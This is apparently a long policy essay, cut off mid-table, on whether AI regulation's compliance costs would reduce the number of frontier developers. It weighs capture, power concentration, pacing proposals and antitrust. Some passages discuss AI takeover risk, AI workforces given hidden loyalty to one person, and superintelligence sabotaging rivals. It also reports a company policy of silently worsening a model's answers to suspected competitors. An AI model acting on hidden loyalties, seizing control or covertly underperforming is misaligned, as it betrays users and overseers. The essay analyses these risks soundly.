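To look for evidence of capture, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and other organizations. Most worked in the United States, and none was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers asked what AI regulation should achieve, what companies wanted from it and how they tried to get it. Two of the researchers classified the answers independently,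 and the other two settled disagreements.

Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers weren't trying to build legal barriers around their products because they hadn't yet made them profitable. The other, an economist, said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

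The interviews support the fear that rules will be weakened more than the fear that rules will keep out competitors. But they are a small, non-random sample of opinions from a time when the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. The argument that developers had no successful products to protect is weaker now that the leading companies make profits to reinvest. The economist's point about training costs still holds, and compliance would have to be expensive to matter compared with them.

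Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, drew the opposite conclusion from events at about the same time. He wrote that the large incumbents had used Senate forums on AI in late 2023 to argue for licences and other rules that would largely cut out competitors. Both accounts could be true, because a few companies can ask for licences while the industry as a whole lobbies for weaker rules. But Ramaswamy's firm had money at stake, which was less obviously true of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed.

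A later study, the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used press coverage instead of interviews. The researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 matching cases. This suggests that companies often try to influence AI policy, but it does not show how often they succeed. Journalists also tend to write about lobbying when it is unusual or controversial, so the total is a poor measure of how common lobbying is.

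### Which rules the companies support

A developer's support for a rule is better evidence of its motives when different motives would lead it to support different rules. The table shows how a company with each of three motives would likely react.

| Proposal | Holding back rivals | Keeping its own costs low | Reducing danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal audits for all developers, however small | Support | Oppose | Support if small developers are dangerous |
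| Strict tests for the largest developers only | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| Duties the company already performs voluntarily | Support | Accept | Support, but ask for more |
| Limits on open-weight models | Support | Little interest | Support if the models are dangerous |
| A ban on state AI laws with no federal replacement | Oppose if the laws burden rivals more | Support | Oppose |

Anthropic's record fits the last column best, at least by its own account. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a Senate proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, according to Fortune. He has supported stricter tests for frontier models than for others. He also thinks any agreement to slow AI development should hold back the best models while letting competitors catch up. If the leaders stopped for six months while others continued at the same pace, a developer seven months behind would end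 up one month behind, so the policy would bring more companies to the frontier.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence of a safety motive. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new expenses while competitors have to match them. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, two years before SB 53 became law, so rules about publishing such policies would cost it little. Suppose a company that cared about safety would back such a bill 90% of the time, and one that wanted to hold back rivals would back it 60% of the time. For someone who thought the two motives equally likely, Anthropic's support should then raise the probability of the safety motive only from 50% to 60%.

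Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would place greater demands on the company. According to TFTC, an online outlet, it would require outside tests of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any model that failed. Since that could include Anthropic's own next product, the proposal is hard to explain as a way of keeping costs low. It could still be a way of holding back rivals, if Anthropic expected to pass the tests more easily than they would.

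OpenAI moved in the same direction in September 2026, when its policy chief, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News. The endorsements make it less likely that OpenAI wanted national rules only to replace stricter state ones. But Newcomer described OpenAI and Anthropic as isolated in that summer's argument over open-weight models, and quoted the head of the software company Hex, who said the two had lost all sympathy because their "bad faith regulatory capture" was so obvious. Companies could favor limits on open models either for safety or to hold back rivals, so the position OpenAI and Anthropic took in that dispute is weak evidence of their motive.

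The rest of the industry has mostly lobbied against regulation. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that most companies had still been trying to override all state regulation six months earlier, though he was describing his own competitors. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. One association spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI, and Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose others. In Europe, companies tried to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the compute threshold for its stricter rules. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so the bills a company pays lobbyists to defeat are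 better evidence of its position than its public endorsements.

This record mainly suggests that companies want to keep their costs low, with Anthropic as a partial exception. If they succeed, complying with the rules will probably remain too cheap to push any frontier developer out.

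## The objection that few developers hold too much power

If compliance costs did push some frontier developers out, a few companies, their leaders or a government working through them could gain AI capabilities that nobody else can check. They could use those capabilities to deprive everyone else of a say in decisions. The remaining developers could also charge more, but the concentration of power may be much harder to reverse than high prices, which a competition authority can sue over and a later entrant can undercut.

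Power can be concentrated even when prices are low. A developer might sell a good model cheaply worldwide while its executives keep a far better one for themselves. Customers would have little reason to complain until the executives used the better model against them.

Power is already unequal, but nobody is close to holding all of it. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes an extreme case as one in which someone uses AI to gain power, others lose theirs, and the change becomes entrenched. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he fears too few people could control AI.

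### From exclusive access to lasting control

Concentration of power among a few developers is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why nothing corrects it.

The process would probably start with one developer's lead. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same gap would mean a much larger difference in ability. On the recent trend of 14 ECI points a year, a two-month lead is worth about 2.3 points. If progress became ten times faster, it would be worth 23 points, or 20 months of progress at today's pace. Cotra fears that neither rival systems nor ordinary institutions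 could then defend against the leader's AI. This could happen with three developers or with nine, as long as one is ahead when the acceleration begins.

The leader would then have to keep its best system to itself. A company that does this loses sales to any close rivals, which a sole developer doesn't have. Competition between three developers therefore gives some protection, until one is so far ahead that it can earn more by using its system than by selling it.

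The people in charge would also need AI that obeys only them. In *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects such a coup to come from the leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials. It warns that they could give an AI workforce a hidden loyalty to one person while it seemed to serve its users. A sole developer could hide this more easily, because no other company would have the expertise to find it. Three developers could examine each other's models, although an insider at any of them could still try to plant a hidden loyalty.

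Next, AI would have to replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball observes that political power has rested on soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, who could all withhold their support. Ball heads a team at OpenAI that studies this problem, though he writes only for himself. He expects that autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could let a state manage without most of these people. AI also makes mass surveillance much cheaper and less laborious, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026). A government would not need to get all of this from a single developer, since it could buy drones from one company and surveillance from another.

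Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) speculates that the first project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might disarm other militaries and sabotage rival projects. That could make its control lasting, because nobody could take it back. Only one project or alliance could reach that position, but it could start out as one of several.

People could also lose control without a coup or a dominant company. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and economies have served people's interests because they needed people's participation. As AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, they need people less, and anyone who resists the change loses out to those who don't. More developers would not prevent this, and stronger competition might speed it up.

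### One Western project or several

The most detailed comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), in which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine an extreme case. They ask whether the West, by which they mainly mean the United States, should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Centralizing would mean merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one, and would require a large government role.

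A single project would reduce racing within the West, though perhaps less than one might expect, because teams inside the project could still compete. Regulation could also slow several projects down without merging them. Competition helps safety in some ways, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

A merger's effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling the West's computing power might extend the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down later, when the most dangerous systems arrive. But China might centralize its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the merged project. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

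Centralizing development would also have an uncertain effect on security against theft. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also attract more serious attacks, possibly sooner. A large enough project could even have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson think centralizing is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill to steal a model and would have even more reason to try.

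They are more confident that centralizing would concentrate power. A single project would control more resources than any one of several competing projects, and no Western rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems widely, so the rest of the world would be weaker by comparison. It would probably also work more closely with the government, because the president has limited time to deal with AI projects.

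Officials could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could limit its legal powers. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would restrain the project once it was powerful enough to ignore them. They consider competition a more reliable protection, because a company has to compete to survive.

Their best guess is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they call the answer very unclear. They think designing either arrangement well matters more than the number of projects.

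One objection is that this conclusion gives too little weight to AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, and say they have not modelled how to weigh it against the risk of concentrated power. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the chance of takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could. Someone who agrees has more to gain from reducing that risk and less reason to fear human dictators, who can stay in power only if AI still obeys them.

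However, the case for centralizing depends on how much it would reduce the risk of takeover, and Hadshar and Davidson expect the reduction to be small. They think China would speed up, and that regulation could restrain Western projects even if there were several. A reader who accepts this reasoning has little reason to centralize, even if they put the risk at 50%. But if centralizing would cut the risk by a fifth, the starting estimate matters a lot, because a 50% risk would fall by 10 percentage points and a 10% risk by only 2.

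### From one project to a few companies

Compliance costs would probably leave several companies in the market, so this analysis of a single project only partly applies. If three developers remained, they would still compete to sell their best models and would manage their computing power separately. The concern about closeness to government is more relevant, since a president could work more closely with three American companies than with five. Access to good models might also get worse, but less than under a single project.

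Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that rising costs would leave only one developer, since there is room for a second as long as the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it.

Developers would become less able to expose each other's misconduct as companies left, but the first departures would matter less than later ones. Suppose each rival has a 50% chance of discovering a hidden loyalty in another developer's model, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one of the four rivals finds it is 94%. With three developers it is 75%, and with two it is 50%. A sole developer has no rivals to find it. Going from five developers to three therefore lowers the chance by 19 percentage points, while going from three to one lowers it by 75. In practice, rivals may miss the same things or agree to keep quiet, so the protection from having five developers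 is probably weaker than calculated. Even so, the danger of having only one developer is a poor guide to the danger of going from five to four.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already account for 88% of the language-model use that businesses build into their own software. It warns that a failure at one of these companies could disrupt many businesses at once. If Meta and xAI left the market, the three leaders would gain at most the remaining 12%, so the risk of such disruption would increase only slightly.

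### Access to the full model

Having more developers would not satisfy every critic of concentration. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, is more concerned with who can use a model without restrictions. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, he argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool is harmless, so a regulator who demands such a guarantee pushes developers to keep their models private and sell only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. Employees with full access can still retrain the model, study its weights (the trained parameters) and use it to build a better one.

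If AI became extremely powerful, outsiders would badly want the same access, and some would get it through theft, bribery or blackmail. Howard fears that a few organizations could then become more powerful than any state, while the public would lack the tools to defend itself. He thinks licences would make this worse by keeping newcomers out. He would rather regulate harmful uses of AI and require people to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure.

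For Howard, ten closed developers would be little better than three, because the public would lack full access either way. Rules against releasing weights would therefore worry him more than the cost of an audit. But two of his premises are weaker now. He argued that a model cannot do harm until someone uses it, yet OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible for the Hugging Face attack that Christiano discusses. Rules covering only finished products would have applied too late. Howard also thought that any large company could train its own leading model for around $100 million. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

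Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, worries that scientists will be able to work at the frontier only with permission from a few companies. He criticizes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after complaints, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

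His solution is a research commons, funded by governments, donors and companies, that would give independent scientists enough computing power to work on frontier AI. He accepts that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, so he does not call for unconditional openness. He concedes that the commons would have less money than the largest companies. It could still employ people who could find faults in those companies' models, which would partly make up for the loss of a rival developer.

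Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, argues in the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) that competition between closed developers is much less risky than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models add further protection. He says he would change his mind if he believed that one model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

Another argument for having several developers is that power can corrupt even people who want to use it for good. People behave well partly because they depend on others, who can refuse to help them. The leaders of a project that could overpower everyone would no longer face that pressure, and the project would attract people who wanted power for its own sake. Even if they ruled kindly, everyone else would live at their mercy. Several projects of similar strength could restrain each other if they did not collude.

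### Whether a state can hold them to account

Wide access has dangers too. A developer can cut off a customer who uses its service to plan an attack, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Each additional developer might also build a dangerous system or have one stolen. By contrast, a government can easily find and watch a few large companies.

In Forethought's account of how an AGI project might become a world government, a private company is the least likely to succeed, because its own government starts with far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the heads of AI companies account for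 only about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These figures are very uncertain because they come from the author's intuitions and a simple model based on them.

Most of that 23% involves a head of government, which weakens the case for relying on the state. One of the two largest routes is an elected leader working with a leading AI company. If there were only three such companies, a government might find them easier to command as well as to supervise, and a leader who wanted to misuse AI would have fewer executives to persuade. The other large route is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. Regulation could make that more likely if it slowed the leading developers in democratic countries but not their foreign rivals.

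Keeping several companies equally advanced would make it harder for any of them to dominate, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in two rules that could apply however many developers there are. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check compliance. The first rule would make it harder for a leading company to keep exclusive access to its models, but it could put a dangerous model on sale sooner.

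### Weighing the two risks

Whether fewer developers would be better depends on how much they would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, compared with how much they would add to the expected harm from captured power. Captured power here means that a small group of people gains lasting control through AI. If a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1, fewer developers are better when

C_many − C_few > (P_few × S_few) − (P_many × S_many)

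C is the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as a takeover by AI systems. P is the chance of captured power, and S is how bad captured power would be compared with a catastrophe. "Many" and "few" refer to the number of developers. S can depend on that number because a small group with no rivals might be harder to remove, even if it was no more likely to seize control.

The table compares two invented sets of numbers. In both, having fewer developers cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. The first set starts near Christiano's estimate, and the second is closer to Hadshar and Davidson's. People are less likely to capture power in the first set, because they can hold power only in futures where they still control AI.

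| | High risk of catastrophe | Low risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, many developers | 50% | 8% |
| Chance of catastrophe, few developers | 45% | 7.2% |
| Chance of captured power, many developers | 6% | 10% |
| Chance of captured power, few developers | 8% | 14% |
| Severity of captured power, many developers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Severity of captured power, few developers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
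| Reduction in catastrophe risk | 5 points | 0.8 points |
| Added harm from captured power | 1.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Better choice | Few developers | Many developers |

In the first column, having fewer developers would still be the better choice if it cut the chance of catastrophe by only 4% of its original level instead of 10%. In the second column, it would have to cut that chance by more than 42% to be the better choice. People who agree about how developers behave can therefore disagree about how many there should be if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

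The left side of the inequality should include only the safety gained because companies leave, not the gain from precautions the rule would require anyway. If a rule removed only the weakest one or two developers, both sides would probably be much smaller than in the table.

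## The view that rules can coordinate developers without removing any

A law can require the same precautions from nine developers as from three. If it does, the law coordinates the developers, and having fewer of them adds the dangers of concentrated power with little or no gain in safety.

In the earlier example, A spent six weeks fixing a dangerous model while B released its own. Suppose the delay costs A $100 million in postponed sales and another $400 million in customers who move to B. If a law makes both companies wait six weeks, A still loses the $100 million but keeps the $400 million. The result would be much the same with eight rivals, as long as the law bound them all.

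Congress can also bind companies that lobbied against a law, whereas a private agreement may collapse if one important company refuses to join. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, rather than any one company, should decide the pace of AI. Under the White House accord, the voluntary steps may later become law, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

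The reply is that someone still has to pass the law, monitor the companies and punish those that break it, which may each be easier with fewer companies. But this would help inspectors only a little, and it would give each company more reason to lobby against the law. It could also make punishment harder. Suspending one of nine developers may disrupt only a small part of the market, while suspending one of three might disrupt a third of it, perhaps including a model that the government's armed forces rely on. The companies would know that the government was reluctant to act.

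### The AI Futures pacing proposal

The most detailed design is *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Pacing means controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of ability. The group describes four options, each of which would bind every American frontier developer.

| Option | What each developer would have to do | Who would probably find it hardest |
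|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve outside customers | Companies with few customers |
| Computing minimums | Use, for example, 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Companies with few customers |
| Older research tools | Use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research | The leaders |
| Risk cap | Keep its estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a limit | Companies whose models need costly precautions |

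The computing minimums would leave companies 5% of their computing for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the proposal requires companies to publish nearly all the code and results produced with the computing reserved for safety. A company that secretly used that computing to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the system worked.

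A percentage limit on the chips used to improve models may favor large companies. A new laboratory with no product has no customers to serve, so it would have to leave most of its chips idle or give their output away. Under a 5% limit, a company with a million chips could use 50,000 to improve its models, while one with 100,000 could use only 5,000. If staying at the frontier takes 20,000, the smaller company would fall behind permanently. But the rule would also slow the leaders, which might reduce the number of chips needed to keep up.

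The nine-month rule would slow the leaders most, because their newest models speed up research the most. Smaller companies could buy access to the same older models if the leaders were willing to sell it. Auditors would still have to check what each company used its models for, and the cost of an audit would not shrink in proportion to the company's size.

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap if the government can run it well. Several outside organizations would get the same access as employees, estimate the chance that a company's work causes a catastrophe in the coming period, and combine their estimates. The government would set a limit on the combined estimate. A company near the limit could slow down, choose a safer design, or monitor its models more closely. A company with strong evidence that its models were safe could go faster.

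The cap would add a fixed cost, though perhaps a small one. A team of 30 assessors paid $400,000 each would cost $12 million a year, which is 0.06% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales and 3% for one with $400 million. The precautions needed to stay under the cap could cost far more, but the proposal includes no estimate of what companies would spend.

The group's example assumes three frontier companies. At full speed, they would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75%. The cap would reduce that chance to about 40%, which the group translates into a limit of roughly 1% a month. The group says these figures are illustrative and highly uncertain.

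The number of companies matters even if they all follow the same rule. If each runs a separate 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 42% with three companies, 60% with five and 80% with nine. To keep the chance at 42%, the government would have to lower the monthly limit to 0.6% for five companies and 0.33% for nine. Companies well behind the leaders would probably run less risk than the rule allowed, so the real difference should be smaller. Still, this is a good reason to doubt that a common rule makes the number of companies irrelevant. Keeping the total risk fixed would also give incumbents a reason to oppose newcomers, because each new company would lower the limit for the others.

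If the cap stretched the 18 months to 30, three companies at 1% a month would also reach 60%, so a slower pace would need a lower monthly limit.

The group admits that companies would press the assessors to call their models safe, and that a government could use a subjective score to punish a company it disliked. Computing minimums are harder to abuse because they set the same percentages for everyone. Many of the institutions also do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework proposed by OpenAI and found that the government would still have to build most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor organizations.

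The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose some form of pacing with little preparation. A commenter on its blog disagrees, arguing that the government's authority under existing statutes is doubtful, that writing a rule routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and that one judge could then block the rule if a company sued. Having fewer companies would only slightly reduce the risk of a lawsuit. If each company had an independent 30% chance of suing, the chance of at least one lawsuit would be 96% with nine companies and 83% with five.

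An American rule also wouldn't bind the four Chinese developers included in the wide count. The group estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. This catch-up time limits how long the United States could slow down alone, whether it had five frontier developers or three.

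### Covering only some developers

A size threshold puts a rule's fixed costs on large companies and keeps small ones in the market, but the rule coordinates only the companies above the threshold. If an exempt company is close behind the leaders, they still have a competitor to race.

Suppose a rule halves the leaders' progress from 14 ECI points a year to seven. An exempt developer that starts seven points, or six months, behind and keeps the old pace would catch up in a year. The leaders would expect this and might demand an end to the rule well before then. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by basing the threshold on how close a company's models are to the frontier, rather than on its sales. The follower would then have to comply as it approached the leaders, when it might still have little revenue to pay for compliance.

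Another option is to base the threshold on what a company does. IFP, an American think tank, proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold for one of these would have incentives to move computing power and staff to wider use of AI, or to making automated research safer. Small companies would not be exempt if they did the risky research, but would otherwise pay little. Every company near a threshold would still have the fixed cost of measuring its research.

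### Paying for compliance

The government can also keep small developers in the market by changing who pays. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which A and B each sell $20 billion a year and C sells $400 million.

| Arrangement | A and B, each | C | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays for itself | $200 million (1% of sales) | $200 million (50%) | none |
| The government pays | none | none | $600 million |
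| A levy on sales pays | $297 million (1.5%) | $6 million (1.5%) | none |

The levy raises the same $600 million but turns a fixed cost into one that grows with sales, so C can follow the full rule and stay in business. A and B would each pay $97 million more than their own compliance costs, partly to support a competitor, and would probably lobby against the levy. Companies also have less reason to keep audits cheap when they don't pay for their own.

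Governments can pay for precautions as well as paperwork. In the earlier table of projects, longer testing cost a company $0.5 billion, was worth $0.1 billion to it and spared the public $2 billion of harm. A payment of slightly more than $0.4 billion, made only if the company ran the longer tests, would make them worthwhile for it.

More funding for safety research may also bring diminishing returns. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that a developer that quadruples the share of its computing power spent on safety research learns about safety only 1.5 times as fast. In the paper's model, raising that share to 25% at every laboratory still leaves a 53.6% chance of catastrophe, down from 75%, because the race continues. These figures depend on the paper's assumptions, but they show why funding safety research may not be a substitute for limiting speed.

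A government could instead change the price of computing power. The same paper cites work by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) on compute prices and safety subsidies. Raising the price targets safety less precisely than paying for testing, because developers use the same chips for safety research and for making models more capable. A higher price makes both more expensive, so the effect on safety depends on which one companies cut back more.

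A tax on computing power can also act as a fixed cost, because every frontier developer needs a large minimum amount of it. In the invented six-company industry, each company received $11 billion and needed $10 billion to stay at the frontier. If $6 billion of the $10 billion went on computing power, a 20% tax would add $1.2 billion to each company's costs and drive one out. If the government returned the revenue in equal payments, all six could stay, and extra computing power would still cost more than it did before the tax.

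### Shared evaluators

Developers could also share the organizations that test their models. Under the plan in Ball (2025), private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees would certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The scheme is optional, so a developer that valued speed more than legal protection could stay out.

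When developers share the fixed cost of designing tests, each pays less as more of them join. If a set of tests costs $90 million to design, each of nine developers would pay $10 million, compared with $30 million if there were only three. A shared evaluator would also be more independent with nine clients, since losing one would mean losing about a ninth of its fees instead of a third. Each developer would still need its own staff to work with the evaluator, which would be hardest for small companies to afford.

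Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to employees', much as bank supervisors do. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for others. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, points out that this step requires no coordination between competitors. The evaluators could reassure each developer about its rivals' precautions, but they would not by themselves slow the developers down.

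A shared auditor could coordinate developers without removing any if they all promised to stop certain work when the auditor reported a dangerous result at any one of them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines a plan of this kind by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. However, competitors who promise to stop work together may break antitrust law.

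### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal in themselves (per se), whatever the intentions behind them. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If two developers agree to test each other's models, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If they agree not to release a model before March, it may treat the agreement as simply restricting output, and so as illegal per se.

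The legal risk therefore depends on how companies come to pause. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides alone, because there is no agreement, but considerable risk if they sign a contract to pause together. The risk with a shared auditor falls in between, because independent and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. A pause required by law would not breach antitrust law. This is a strong argument for a common rule over a private agreement, however many developers there are.

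The Justice Department can bring criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and customers can also sue. Four subscribers have already filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They allege that an agreement to slow development would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

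Lawyers disagree about how such a case should end. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies hurt themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented joint safety procedures as the aim and later releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, formerly policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. Developers under a common rule could also break the law by agreeing to do only the minimum the rule requires. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to go beyond the legal requirements on emissions.

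The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the authorities can limit any damages they owe to the actual harm instead of triple that amount. Felstead thinks the act probably covers joint tests and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it may not cover a pause. He suggests amending it to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

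Having fewer developers could leave less legal room for cooperation. Guidelines issued by US antitrust agencies in 2000 treated joint research as legally safe if at least three comparable, independent research efforts remained outside it. Under that test, up to six of nine developers could have worked together, but only two of five and none of three. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, and Felstead doubts that the test would have helped frontier developers anyway. The principle behind it still challenges the expectation that consolidation would make agreements easier, because an agreement that includes every important competitor leaves customers without an alternative.

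### Requests for guidance and an exemption

Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei went further and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as a narrow waiver for joint safety work, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start safety work.

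Officials were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption for safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

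The agencies could clarify the law without creating an exemption. In 2014 they issued a statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and Woodward has mentioned it as a precedent. A similar statement on AI could cover accident reports, weaknesses in models and methods of defence. It would be less useful for an agreement on release dates, which are much closer to what competitors normally decide for themselves. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer would not bind the department later or stop customers from suing.

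The same distinction applies to the regular meetings planned under the White House accord. The law firm Baker Botts' late-October summary, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), mentions the companies' commitment to meet but does not discuss its antitrust risk. The general advice in Mondaq's article is to define joint work narrowly, limit exchanges of commercially sensitive information and keep decisions independent. At such a meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI would run fairly little antitrust risk by comparing methods for detecting a dangerous model, but much more by discussing when to release their next models.

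The Justice Department and the FTC began work on new guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They do not appear to have issued any guidance on AI safety agreements since the accord. On 17 November, the Chamber was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

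## Whether compliance costs remove frontier developers

A rule reduces the number of frontier developers only if it costs a company more than the company can gain by staying in frontier development. A compliance bill of $30 million a year would ruin many businesses, but a leading AI developer now spends billions of dollars on computing power every quarter.

### How fixed costs limit the number of companies

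A standard economic model shows how large compliance costs would have to be to drive a developer out. Suppose n identical companies sell the same service, and each decides how much to supply. A is the highest price any buyer would pay minus the cost of supplying one more unit. The price falls by b for each extra unit on the market. If each company supplies q units, its margin on each is A − bnq.

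A company that supplies one more unit earns that margin but lowers the price of its other q units by b each, which costs it bq. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, so A − bnq = bq, and q = A/(b(n+1)). The margin is then A/(n+1). Multiplying margin by quantity gives each company's gross profit, meaning its profit before fixed costs:

gross profit = A²/(b(n+1)²)

Companies enter until the next one could not cover its fixed cost, F. The industry therefore has n companies when

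A²/(b(n+2)²) < F ≤ A²/(b(n+1)²)

The table applies this to the earlier hypothetical industry, in which six companies each had $11 billion a year left after running costs and needed $10 billion to stay at the frontier.

| Companies | Gross profit of each | Yearly compliance cost above which one leaves |
|---|---|---|
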